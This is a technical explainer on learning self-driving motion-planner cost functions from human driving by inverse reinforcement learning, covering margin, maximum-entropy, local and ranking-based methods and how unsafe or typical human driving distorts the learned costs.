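# Human driving as near-optimal demonstration: learning cost functions and filtering out unsafe trajectories

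## How a cost function is learned from recorded driving

A self-driving car's motion planner is the software that produces its trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. Many planners generate a set of possible trajectories, use a formula called the cost function to compute a cost for each, and send the one with the lowest cost to the steering and brakes. The cost function therefore largely determines how the car drives. For about twenty years, researchers have tried to learn this function from recordings of human drivers instead of writing it by hand. This works only if the drivers' choices were close to optimal, at least on average, because their mistakes also end up in the learned function.

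### Scoring the candidates

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairly simple planner. It takes ten target speeds between zero and the speed limit, combines each with the available sideways moves (keep the lane, go left, go right), and draws a smooth five-second curve for every combination. These roughly 10 to 30 curves are the candidate set. Other planners use far more candidates. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) describes one at Volkswagen that compares about 4,000 in each planning cycle. Some planners use the cost function to choose a trajectory without listing candidates at all. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) gives the general form as an optimisation problem, in which the planner minimises a cost while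 respecting the vehicle's dynamics and staying out of occupied space.

To compute a cost, the planner first measures some properties of the trajectory, called features. Huang and colleagues use seven: the shortfall from the speed limit, the largest acceleration, the largest jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), the largest sideways acceleration, the time gap to the car ahead, the distance to cars alongside, and predicted collisions. The cost is then a weighted sum. Writing τ for a trajectory, f for its features and w for the weights,

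c(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + … = w·f(τ)

A cost of this form is linear, and each weight in it is a price per unit of the feature.

Suppose the car comes up behind a slow van and can either stay two seconds behind it or close up to one second. Huang and colleagues' gap feature is exp(−h²), where h is the smallest time gap in seconds, so its value is 0.02 for staying back and 0.37 for closing up. Suppose also that the car averages 30% below the speed limit if it stays back and 20% below if it closes up. The cost is then 0.30·w_speed + 0.02·w_gap for staying back and 0.20·w_speed + 0.37·w_gap for closing up, so the planner stays back as long as the weight on speed is less than 3.5 times the weight on the gap feature.

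Nobody knows in advance what that ratio should be, and real planners have more than two weights. Frenetix, a planner that generates its candidates by sampling, has thirteen, according to *PlannerForge* (2026). Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* that the terms can overlap or conflict, and that a setting that suits one scene may not suit the next. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) consider a rule for merging onto a motorway that gives one point for every action that brings the two cars' speeds closer. The rule leaves out how much room to leave in front and behind, so somebody has to add terms and tune again. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell call the usual procedure "guess-and-check" in *Learning to Search*.

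A recent alternative is to have a language model set the cost function's weights. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the model receives a description of the scene and a user's wishes and returns a whole number from 0 to 10 for each weight. This approach still relies on what people can put into words about driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) chose driving as an example because its trade-offs are hard to write down, and proposed starting from an expert's behaviour instead.

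### The condition, and why zero satisfies it

A demonstration is a trajectory that a human driver actually drove and that serves as a training example. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from demonstrations to the cost function that would explain them. (Much of the literature speaks of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) If the driver chose the best option, the demonstration τ* must cost no more than any alternative:

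c(τ*) ≤ c(τ) for every τ in the candidate set

In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) state the same condition for whole policies, which are rules that give an action for every situation. Under the true reward, the expert's policy must do at least as well as any other policy from every starting point.

This condition barely constrains the weights. If a driver hangs back behind the van, it implies only that the weight on speed is at most 3.5 times the weight on closeness, so ratios of 3, 1 and 0.01 all satisfy it. Worse, setting every weight to zero also satisfies it, because every trajectory then has zero cost. The condition then holds for any driver, even one who drives into the van, and a planner with that cost function has no basis for choosing one trajectory over another.

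Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a central issue of the field. Recording more drives won't remove it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

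The bare condition is too strict for imperfect drivers. Suppose a driver hangs back on Monday and closes up on Tuesday in exactly the same situation. Monday's drive requires a speed weight of at most 3.5 times the closeness weight, and Tuesday's requires at least 3.5 times. Both requirements hold only if the two options have exactly the same cost. With a few more such inconsistencies in other situations, the all-zero cost may be the only one that satisfies the condition. Any usable method has to fix this problem as well as the condition's looseness for perfect drivers.

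### Winning by a margin

Ng and Russell's own suggestion was to prefer the reward that separates the observed behaviour most clearly from its rivals. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, turned this idea into a method for path planners. The demonstration now has to win by a margin m, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from it:

c(τ) ≥ c(τ*) + m(τ) − ξ

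All-zero weights no longer satisfy the constraint, because they give every trajectory a cost of zero and leave no margin between the demonstration and the alternatives. The slack term ξ lets a demonstration miss its margin with a penalty, so one unusual drive does not make the whole problem unsolvable. The method minimizes both the size of the weights and the slack. Without a limit on size, any weights that give the demonstration the lowest cost could be scaled up to meet any margin.

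*Learning to Search* describes a training loop that begins by planning a path with the current costs. The algorithm then raises the cost of features along the planned path and lowers the cost of features along the demonstrated path. It repeats these steps until the planner reproduces the demonstration. During training, it also artificially lowers the cost of bad options, so that the demonstration has to have a lower cost than they do by a margin.

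In one of the 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues trained the planner on two sets of example paths over the same map, one that kept to the road and one that suggested someone trying not to be seen. On a new part of the map, the planner produced whichever kind of path it had been trained on, because nothing in the mathematics favours the road-following examples.

Margin methods are still in use. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), training pushes the cost of the human's trajectory below that of every sampled alternative. The required margin grows with the alternative's distance from the human's trajectory, and grows further if the alternative hits something or leaves the drivable area. An alternative that stays close to the human's path but clips a kerb must therefore still have a clearly higher cost.

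### Choosing with a probability

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that margin methods struggle when no cost function makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else, which happens often when people are imperfect. They dropped the requirement that the driver always pick the cheapest option. In their model the driver picks each trajectory with a probability that falls exponentially with its cost:

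P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Σ exp(−c(τ′)), with the sum running over all candidates τ′

Learning finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable under a Boltzmann-rational model of the driver. In this model, "near-optimal" means that the driver is more likely to choose lower-cost trajectories but does not always choose the best one. All-zero weights predict that the driver picks at random, which is usually wrong. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) notes that larger weights overall describe a more deterministic driver.

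Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on whole routes rather than on manoeuvres lasting seconds. They used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, a modest improvement over 75.3% for the maximum-margin method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

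The human's exact trajectory is almost never among a planner's candidates. The usual solution, called projection, is to replace the demonstration with the most similar candidate. Huang and colleagues choose the candidate whose end point is closest to the human's. Rosbach and colleagues compare position and heading along the whole trajectory, and discard the example if even the best match is too far off.

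The Volkswagen results suggest that learning can compete with expert tuning. Starting from weights set by a motion-planning expert, training reduced the average distance between the planner's choice and a human drive by 22% on straight test segments and by 4% on curvy ones. The comparison slightly favors learning because the expert had tuned for driving in general, while the learned weights were specific to a type of road. Success was also measured by closeness to the human drive.

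### Why the averages decide everything

The maximum-entropy fit has a property that matters a great deal for the near-optimality assumption. For one demonstration, the logarithm of its probability is −w·f(τ*) minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Now raise the weight on closeness a little. The first part falls in proportion to how close the human drove. The second part improves in proportion to how close the model expects the driver to be, averaged over all the candidates with their current probabilities. Raising the weight therefore pays as long as the model expects more tailgating than the recordings contain, and lowering it pays in the reverse case. The fit settles where the two are equal, for every feature at once. Over n demonstrations, with Sᵢ the candidate set for the i-th,

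(1/n) Σᵢ f(τᵢ*) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{τ∈Sᵢ} P(τ) f(τ)

The left side is the average features of the demonstrations, and the right side is the average features that the fitted model predicts. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already made matching these averages the goal. If the cost is linear in the features and the average features match, the average costs match too, whatever the driver's true weights are. The learner therefore does as well as the demonstrator without having to recover those weights. But if the demonstrator drives badly, the learner's average cost will be just as high.

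Once the candidate sets are fixed, the fit depends on the demonstrations only through those averages. A fleet of uniformly moderate drivers gives the same cost function as one that is half timid and half reckless if their averages match in the same situations. Any flaw in the demonstrations that shifts an average also changes the learned cost. In the van example, if drivers hang back nine times out of ten, the model puts the cost of closing up ln 9 ≈ 2.2 above the cost of hanging back. If they hang back only four times out of five, the difference shrinks to ln 4 ≈ 1.4. This change is the same whether the extra tailgating came from impatience, a phone, or a good reason that the features don't capture.

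In practice the match is only approximate. Huang and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, as does *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, and this pulls the solution slightly away from equality. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without bound for a driver who always hung back. Projection also changes the averages, because the fit uses the stand-in candidate's features instead of the recorded trajectory's. If the planner generates only smooth curves, projection can remove a twitch of the steering wheel, but it will not remove following too closely, because the planner can generate that behavior.

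The equality also concerns averages under the probability model, whereas most planners on the road take the candidate with the lowest cost. Xu and colleagues warn that a planner may match the human's average features and still choose a quite different trajectory in a given situation. They keep the same exponential probabilities but choose the weights that minimise the expected distance between the planner's trajectory and the human's. This fits the cost to individual drives instead of averages, but the result still depends on how good those drives are.

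### Copying the actions instead

A more direct way to use recordings is to skip the cost function and train a model to output what the driver did. This is called direct imitation, or behaviour cloning. Its best-known early example is ALVINN, a 1989 neural network that turned a camera image of the road into a steering angle. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), today's much larger networks use the same principle.

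The classic problem is drift. A small error puts the car slightly off any path a human would have driven. The model has few examples from there, so its next error is larger. Gammelli and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to let the model drive, ask the expert what they would have done in the situations it got into, and train it again on the answers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that covering more situations is not enough, because demonstrations can contain errors and mix different people's styles.

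A learned cost function transfers to new situations better than copied actions do. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. Copying the expert teaches it to turn right at a certain junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could teach it that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, which applies anywhere. A planner can also combine a learned cost with hard limits, as the Volkswagen planner does when it makes its final selection.

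But mistakes transfer in the same way. A cloned habit of cutting in at one kind of merge mostly stays at that kind of merge. In a cost function with seven weights, the same habit lowers the penalty on small gaps everywhere. Seven weights are too few to fit every slip by every driver, so IRL may be less sensitive to isolated errors and more sensitive to shared habits. IRL also requires more of the data than cloning, which needs only actions worth copying. The driver's choice must give information about all the options the driver turned down.

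### Whose driving

How much to trust the assumption that human driving is near-optimal depends on who was driving, and researchers use two different sources of recordings. One is a developer's own trained staff driving an instrumented car. For example, Rosbach and colleagues recorded manual drives in a prototype vehicle. Trained staff know they are being recorded, and driving carefully is part of their job.

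The other source is ordinary traffic filmed from above. The standard example is NGSIM, a United States government dataset recorded by cameras on tall buildings beside motorways. Arora and Doshi suggest using it to learn the safety and speed preferences of a "typical driver" at a difficult merge. Those preferences are a reasonable basis for predicting nearby cars, but less obviously a good basis for driving, because the typical driver at a congested merge may well be following too closely. The footage also doesn't show the driver's purpose. Someone who swerves across two lanes may be reckless or may be about to miss an exit, and the features look the same in both cases.

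Huang and colleagues used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 104,000 twenty-second scenes. Each scene has one track labelled as the self-driving car, along with the tracks of everyone around it. They used the surrounding vehicles to learn how traffic moves, but fitted the cost function only to the labelled car because its tracks "do not contain aggressive and unsafe behaviors". This is a judgement about a class of drivers, not a check on each manoeuvre, and it leaves only one usable driver per scene. The judgement is at least plausible for staff drivers, but Huang and colleagues did not extend it to the drivers around them.

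## What near-optimal means in exact, local and noisy versions

Huang and colleagues trusted the labelled car because its tracks contained no aggressive driving, which is a judgment about safety. IRL instead needs the driver's actions to have had a low cost compared with the available alternatives. Such driving is usually called "near-optimal", a term that covers claims of very different strength. A single counterexample refutes the strictest claim, while the loosest allows so much that it takes some care to specify what would count against it.

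### No cheaper alternative

A demonstration is exactly optimal if no trajectory in the candidate set has a lower cost, so a single lower-cost candidate disproves exact optimality. Such a candidate can be hard to identify because the driver's true cost function is unknown, but sometimes it can be identified without knowing the weights. Suppose a driver follows one second behind a slow van when a two-second gap would have given the same speed and comfort. If the cost function penalizes closeness at all, the two-second gap had a lower cost, and the driver was not exactly optimal.

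In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far real behaviour can depart from each standard model of the demonstrator before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They proved that a method that assumes exact optimality tolerates no departure. Their analysis allows the reward to take any form, so a planner with seven weights may do better in practice. But the theory does not guarantee that demonstrations from a mostly optimal driver will yield a mostly correct cost function.

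An obvious repair is to allow a fixed shortfall. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe each demonstrator as at most ε-suboptimal. For trajectories, this means

c(τ*) ≤ c(τ) + ε for every τ in the candidate set

ε has meaning only relative to the scale of the costs. Suppose closing up on the van costs 0.3 more than hanging back. A driver who closes up counts as near-optimal with ε = 0.5. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the difference to 3, so the same driver no longer counts, even though a planner would choose the same trajectories with either set of weights. Kim and colleagues therefore first fix the scale by making the rewards for all situations and actions add up to one. Every driver is ε-suboptimal for some ε, so the claim that drivers are near-optimal in this sense can be refuted only if it comes with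 both a value of ε and a scale.

### No small change that helps

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, require only that a demonstration be locally optimal, meaning that no small change to it would lower its cost. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poorly chosen route. Any small change to the steering or pedals would make the drive worse, even though a different route would have been better. On a scale of seconds, the equivalent is someone who follows the van smoothly at a well-judged distance when overtaking would have had a lower cost.

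The method starts from the same exponential probabilities as the maximum-entropy fit. The hard part of that fit is the denominator, a sum over everything the driver could have done. Levine and Koltun replace the true cost around the demonstration with a quadratic bowl that has the same slope and curvature there, and for a bowl the sum has a simple formula. Write g for the slope of the total cost with respect to the driver's d control inputs, and H for the matrix of its curvatures. The log-probability of the demonstration is then

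log P ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|H| − (d/2) log 2π

The first term is zero when the demonstration lies at the bottom of the bowl, and becomes more negative as the slope grows. The second term favours steep-sided bowls. It also rules out the all-zero cost function, because a flat cost function gives the demonstration a log-probability of minus infinity.

If the only input is the car's distance y from the centre of its lane, and the cost is wy², then the slope is 2wy and the curvature is 2w, so the log-probability is −wy² + ½ log 2w plus a constant. Over many observations, the best-fitting weight is one divided by twice the average of y². A driver who typically strays 10 cm produces a weight of 50 per square metre, and one who typically strays 50 cm produces a weight of 2. The calculation uses only y, so it gives the same weight whether or not the driver should have been in the other lane.

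A trajectory is not locally optimal if even one small change would have improved it, such as braking half a second earlier to avoid a jolt without losing time. Such an improvement corresponds to a nonzero gradient, which the formula makes unlikely but not impossible, so the method assumes optimality that is both local and noisy.

Levine and Koltun tested the method on a simulated navigation task where they knew the true reward, using 4 to 64 examples. When the examples were only locally optimal, their method still converged on the right behaviour. Maximum-entropy IRL failed to do so with any number of examples, partly because it had to run on a coarse grid.

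Under the weaker assumption, each demonstration provides less information. If a driver follows the van without overtaking, the local method learns from how steadily the driver keeps the gap but not from the decision to stay behind. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that older methods can extract more from each demonstration when the demonstrations are globally optimal. Their method also needs features that change smoothly, so a feature that jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision is a poor fit.

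### Mistakes that become rarer as they become costlier

The Boltzmann-rational model keeps all the alternatives in view and lets the driver make mistakes. Its general form has one more number than the version given earlier, the rationality parameter β:

P(τ) = exp(−βc(τ)) / Σ exp(−βc(τ′))

At β = 0 the driver picks a trajectory at random, and as β approaches infinity the driver always picks the lowest-cost trajectory. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out that exact optimality is the infinite-β limit.

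If two trajectories differ in cost by one unit, a driver chooses the lower-cost one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which is 55% at β = 0.2 and 99.3% at β = 5. The driver's average excess cost is 0.45 units at β = 0.2 and 0.007 at β = 5. This average connects the noisy version to ε, because Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming only that a person's choices come within ε of the best on average. A larger ε then corresponds to a smaller β.

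In the formula, β and the cost appear only as a product, so a one-unit cost difference at β = 5 gives the same probabilities as a five-unit difference at β = 1. A consistent driver with mild preferences and an erratic driver with strong ones can therefore be impossible to distinguish, however many recordings are available. Most researchers set β to 1, so the fitted weights include its effect. This doesn't affect a planner that picks the lowest cost, because multiplying every cost by five leaves their order unchanged. But large fitted weights show only that drivers were predictable, not that they were close to optimal.

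Separating the two requires outside information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β takes a calibration reward, meaning a task where the researcher already knows what the person is trying to achieve. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this by giving people a known reward to pursue and measuring how often they fell short, but traffic recordings include no such task.

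A wrong β harms learning when the weights cannot rescale to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 possible reward functions, comparing the default β = 1 with a value fitted to the simulated person. The default gave clearly worse results when the person was much noisier than it implied, and they advise choosing a β that is too low rather than too high when in doubt. If a choice is worse than the best by Δ, its probability under the true cost is at most exp(−βΔ). At β = 5, a single one-unit mistake is therefore enough to make the true cost function look very improbable.

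Mixing drivers causes a similar problem, because one overall scale can account for a single β but not for a different β for each driver. If researchers knew each driver's β, the fit would weight that driver's features in proportion to it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a similar weighting for the human judgements used to train language models, letting β vary between judgements so that less reliable ones count for less.

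The noisy model is more robust than the exact one to wrong assumptions about how the person chooses, though how robust depends on what the learned cost is for. Skalse and Abate analyse the version in which the person chooses action by action. If the learned reward only has to identify the best action in each situation, the person need not follow the exponential formula, as long as they sometimes take every action and take the best one most often. If the reward must also rank whole ways of behaving correctly, only the assumed value of β can be wrong. This stricter requirement matters for a planner whose safety checks may reject its first choice and leave it with the second or third.

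### What would count against the noisy version

No single choice can refute the Boltzmann-rational model, because the model gives every option some probability. Choice frequencies can't refute it either if the cost function may take any form. Skalse and Abate observe that any behaviour in which every action sometimes occurs is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. The model becomes testable when the same few weights have to explain many situations, because mistakes must then become rarer at a fixed rate as their cost rises. If drivers choose an option one unit worse than the best 37 times for every 100 times they choose the best, they should choose an option two units worse about 14 times. A high-cost mistake that most drivers make out of habit would break this pattern.

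*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) found that the Boltzmann-rational model also wrongly predicts how choices change when the list of alternatives changes. People were asked online to choose a path around an obstacle. When the good options were one path on the left and one on the right, 47.5% chose the left. A second group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The model treats each path as a separate option, so it predicted that only 23% would go left, but 41% did. These were 37 people looking at a grid on a screen, so the result is modest evidence about driving, but the flaw is in the formula and applies to any set of trajectories.

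A planner's candidate set contains many near-duplicates. Suppose it has ten slightly different ways of keeping the lane and one way of changing it, all equally good. The model then predicts a lane change one time in eleven. If drivers change lanes half the time, the model can match that rate only if the fit lowers the lane change's cost by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units, which implies a preference that no driver has. Bobu and colleagues correct for this by reducing the probability of trajectories that have many close neighbours.

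We cannot tell from a model's good fit whether drivers made mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a tradition in economics that derives the same formula from different assumptions. That tradition assumes that people always choose the best option, and that their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that influenced them.

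*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) gives courtesy as an example of a reason that an observer could miss. It describes a cost function fitted to 100 left lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway and tested on another 53. Adding a feature for courtesy towards other drivers made the cost function better at reproducing what people did. This suggests that some behaviour that would count as error under a purely selfish cost function was consideration for other drivers.

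### Ordinary traffic at a roundabout

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, say that recordings of ordinary traffic are "not necessarily optimal or near-optimal". They consider even Levine and Koltun's local version practically impossible to satisfy with such data, particularly when nobody knows in advance which features drivers care about. They therefore use the Boltzmann-rational model with β set to 1 and focus mainly on choosing good alternative trajectories for the denominator.

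Their sampler first draws collision-free paths, then smooths them so that a car could follow them. For each path, it computes the fastest speed profile that the car's physical limits allow and adds variations around it. If another car is approaching, it does this separately for yielding and for going first. Finally, it evens out the samples across the range of feature values to avoid the near-duplicate problem that Bobu and colleagues identified.

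This relaxes the optimality assumption by allowing drivers to choose badly among the samples, but it partly restores the assumption because the samples reflect a belief that drivers avoid collisions and like to arrive quickly. Wu and colleagues also assume that all the drivers share roughly the same reward function, and describe the result as an average over the drivers.

They used recordings from two American roundabouts. One set had 113 cars driving freely, 80 for training and 33 for testing. The other had 233 pairs in which one car was merging in front of or behind another, 150 for training and 83 for testing. They compared their method with Levine and Koltun's, with one that replaces the denominator with the single best trajectory, and with guided cost learning, which uses neural networks instead of hand-picked features. Each distance below is the average gap between the predicted and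 recorded trajectories.

| Method | Free driving | Merging | Training time, free driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.21 m | 0.066 m | 6 minutes |
| Levine and Koltun | 0.23 m | 0.14 m | 60 minutes |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 m | 0.14 m | 30 hours |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 m | 1.53 m | 40 minutes |

In free driving, the difference between the first two methods is small compared with the variation between drives. In merging, the sampling method halves the error. One plausible reason is that merging involves a decision to yield or go, and a method that considers only small changes learns nothing from that decision. The neural network probably did poorly because the training set was small, as Wu and colleagues say.

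The sampling method's error in merging rose only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres on road layouts that were not in the training data. In free driving, it rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres on new roads. Evening out the samples reduced the error in free driving, which was 0.26 metres without this step, but slightly increased the error in merging.

Wu and colleagues also report that their cost function gave the recorded drives the highest probability in all 33 free-driving tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they calculated every method's probabilities over samples from their own sampler. In the merging data, where the candidate set already excluded collisions, the two features for distance to the other car received weights of 0.007 and 0.022, compared with 1 for forward acceleration and braking.

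### Safe, expert, human-like and typical

Wu and colleagues call a trajectory more human-like the closer it is to the recorded drive. By that measure, if the driver drifted towards the kerb while reaching for a drink, the most human-like trajectory would drift too, and a planner that stayed in the middle of the lane would score worse. The experiment therefore shows that the method predicts drivers well, but it doesn't show whether they drove near-optimally.

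Safe driving isn't necessarily near-optimal. Someone who drives at 40 km/h on an empty, straight road with a limit of 80 endangers hardly anyone, but gives up a lot of time for very little extra safety or comfort. Most people would consider that far from the best trade-off.

The reverse also happens. Levine and Koltun recorded people in a driving simulator acting out different styles, including tailgating. The reward function they learned from the tailgater was high just behind other cars. A simulated car driven by that function spent 111 seconds within two car-lengths behind other vehicles, compared with 99.5 seconds for the human. The tailgater's driving was close to optimal for someone who wants to tailgate. All three versions of the assumption judge driving against a cost function, and the function that explains a driver's choices may be one that no passenger would accept.

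Expert driving isn't necessarily near-optimal either, because a driver can skillfully carry out a plan that is bad for the people in the car. A racing driver on a public road, for example, might brake later and corner faster than anyone else could, with perfect control, and make the passengers ill.

Typical driving is the easiest to confuse with near-optimal driving, because the Boltzmann-rational model assigns lower cost to more frequent behavior. Suppose that at one junction, seven drivers in ten illegally roll through the stop sign and three stop. The fitted model then gives rolling through a cost ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 units lower than stopping. This difference accurately describes how people drive at that junction, and it would help a self-driving car predict what the car in front will do. But if the planner chooses its own trajectory by minimizing the same cost, it will roll through the stop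 sign every time.

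## Human driving as near the top of a ranking on average

In *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Xia and colleagues at Baidu (2018) train a planner's cost function by comparing each human drive with random trajectories from the same starting situation. They assume only that the human drives rank near the top of those trajectories on average, so no particular drive has to be the best available.

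Unlike exact optimality, the ranking assumption allows some candidates in every scene to cost less than the human's drive, as long as there are few of them. Because the rank is averaged over scenes, it also allows some terrible drives. A driver who beats 95% of the random trajectories in every scene has an average rank of 95%, and so does one who beats all of them in 95 of 100 scenes and none in the other five. The assumption is also looser than the Boltzmann-rational model, because it doesn't specify how fast mistakes become rarer as their cost rises.

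Nobody can check the ranking directly because it depends on the true cost function, but a benchmark score can serve as a rough substitute. NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, simulates a planned trajectory for four seconds and gives it up to 100 points for safety, progress and comfort. *DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that human drives average 94.8 points. It also reports the best score in each scene among the candidates that a learned scorer ranked highest, which averaged 96.1 for the top 16 candidates and 98.7 for the top 256. By this measure, the human drives were good, but on average a better trajectory was available. The human drives lost points almost entirely on progress.

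### Training against random trajectories

Baidu's cost function is a small neural network. It combines 21 measurements, such as speed, jerk and the distance to the nearest obstacle, into one number for each of 18 moments over about eight seconds. The trajectory's cost is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights are also learned in training.

For every recorded situation, the training program samples random trajectories with the same starting point. It computes the cost of the human's trajectory τ* and of a random trajectory τ with the same network and the same weights, an arrangement known as a Siamese network. It then takes the difference y = c(τ*) − c(τ) and applies a "leaky" loss:

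L(y) = y if y ≥ 0, and 0.05y if y < 0

If y is positive, the random trajectory had a lower cost than the human's, and the loss grows with the difference. If y is negative, the human's trajectory had the lower cost, and the loss keeps falling as the difference widens, but only a twentieth as fast. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all samples and scenes. This resembles maximum-margin learning, but the program draws the alternatives at random, so it doesn't have to plan the best path under the current costs in every round.

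Fan and colleagues write the difference in this loss as the human's value minus the sample's value, and they define value as a sum of rewards. The formula works only if "value" means cost, because if higher values were better, minimising the loss would teach the planner to prefer almost anything to what the human did. Baidu's patent on the method, *Auto-tuning Motion Planning System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2022), supports this reading because it gives the difference as the demonstration's cost minus the sample's cost, plus a small constant.

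The patent's formula takes the absolute value of that sum. Minimising it would push every sample towards costing exactly the small constant more than the human drive, whether the sample was nearly perfect or hit a wall. The inventors probably meant to apply a penalty only when a sample's cost doesn't exceed the human drive's by at least the constant.

The leaky loss also sets a numerical threshold for "near the top". An all-zero cost function has a loss of zero. Any other cost function does better only if the human's total winning margin over all samples is more than 20 times the total losing margin. A few narrow defeats therefore have little effect, but a few large ones can outweigh hundreds of small wins. Once a function meets this threshold, multiplying all its costs by ten makes the loss ten times more negative, so the scale of the costs must be limited, as in margin methods.

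### Keeping the comparison within one scene

Suppose drivers on a motorway do 110 km/h while the random trajectories average 120, and drivers in town do 30 while the random trajectories average 40. In both places, the lesson is to go slightly slower than the average sample. Comparing all the human trajectories with all the random ones at once would obscure this, because the 80 km/h difference between the two roads is much larger than the 10 km/h difference between drivers and samples. A town sample at 40 would look too slow next to a motorway driver at 110, although it is faster than the drivers in town.

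Fan and colleagues call this problem background shifting. They illustrate it with two artificial scenes, each with one human point and 100 random points plotted on two features. The second scene is a copy of the first with every point moved by the same amount. The same direction best separates the human point from the random points in both scenes, but pooling the scenes produces a different direction, which is wrong for both.

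Subtracting within a scene solves this. If the scene adds a fixed amount b to the features of every trajectory, then with a linear cost

w·(f(τ*) + b) − w·(f(τ) + b) = w·(f(τ*) − f(τ))

and b disappears. With Baidu's neural network the cancellation isn't exact, but the program still never compares a town trajectory with a motorway one. Subtraction can't help if the right trade-off itself differs between scenes, for example if a gap that is fine in town is too short on a motorway. The network then needs features that describe the situation, such as the speed limit, which Baidu's includes.

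The maximum-entropy fit also compares candidates within a scene, because the sum in its denominator covers only that scene's candidates.

### What Baidu trained on

The recordings came from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving. After filtering, they provided 718 million frames, for which the program generated 2.8 billion random trajectories.

The frame count is hard to reconcile with the number of hours. The patent gives a tenth of a second as an example of a planning cycle, and at that rate 718 million frames would take about 20,000 hours to record. However a frame was defined, neighbouring frames must have been nearly identical, so there were far fewer than 718 million independent examples.

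The totals work out to about four random trajectories per frame, although the patent mentions hundreds. A drive that beats 95% of all possible samples would beat all four in its frame about 81% of the time, so four samples are too few to show where a single drive ranks. They can still be enough for training, because the loss adds up over many frames.

The filter removed frames with no obstacles or speed changes, since frames of a car cruising alone on an empty road show little about how its driver weighs speed against distance. But it did not check whether the driving was safe, so it would keep frames of a driver tailgating a van in stop-and-go traffic. It may even raise the proportion of unsafe driving in the data. Suppose 1% of frames are unsafe, all in traffic, and the filter removes half of all frames, all from empty roads. The unsafe share then rises to 2%. Baidu relied on its expert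 drivers to drive well and on averaging to offset whatever they did badly.

### Smoother, but no safer in the test

Fan and colleagues tested the learned cost in more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each, covering stops, turns, lane changes, yielding and overtaking. For comparison, they trained a second cost function as a classifier that labels trajectories, pooled from all the scenes, as human or random. They call it a GAN (generative adversarial network), although it used random samples where a GAN normally has a generator trained to produce samples that the classifier mislabels.

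| Share of the simulation within the limit | Ranking within scenes | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100% | 100% |
| Below the speed limit | 100% | 99.49% |
| Forward acceleration or braking below 4.0 | 99.33% | 86.80% |
| Forward jerk below 6.0 | 97.77% | 71.20% |
| Sideways acceleration below 4.0 | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Sideways jerk below 6.0 | 82.77% | 82.57% |

The ranking method made the car's forward motion much smoother and kept it within the speed limit slightly more often. The results for sideways motion barely differ, as expected, because the learned cost determined only the car's speed along a path that was already fixed.

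The collision result doesn't distinguish between the two methods. One likely reason is the planner around the cost function. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes this planner, whose last step smooths the speed within hard bounds, including a range of allowed positions at each moment that keeps the car clear of obstacles. A mediocre cost function could pass a collision test inside such a planner. Baidu USA's patent also excludes trajectories blocked by obstacles from the set the planner samples. Even without these protections, zero collisions in 3,400 cases would be compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 1,100.

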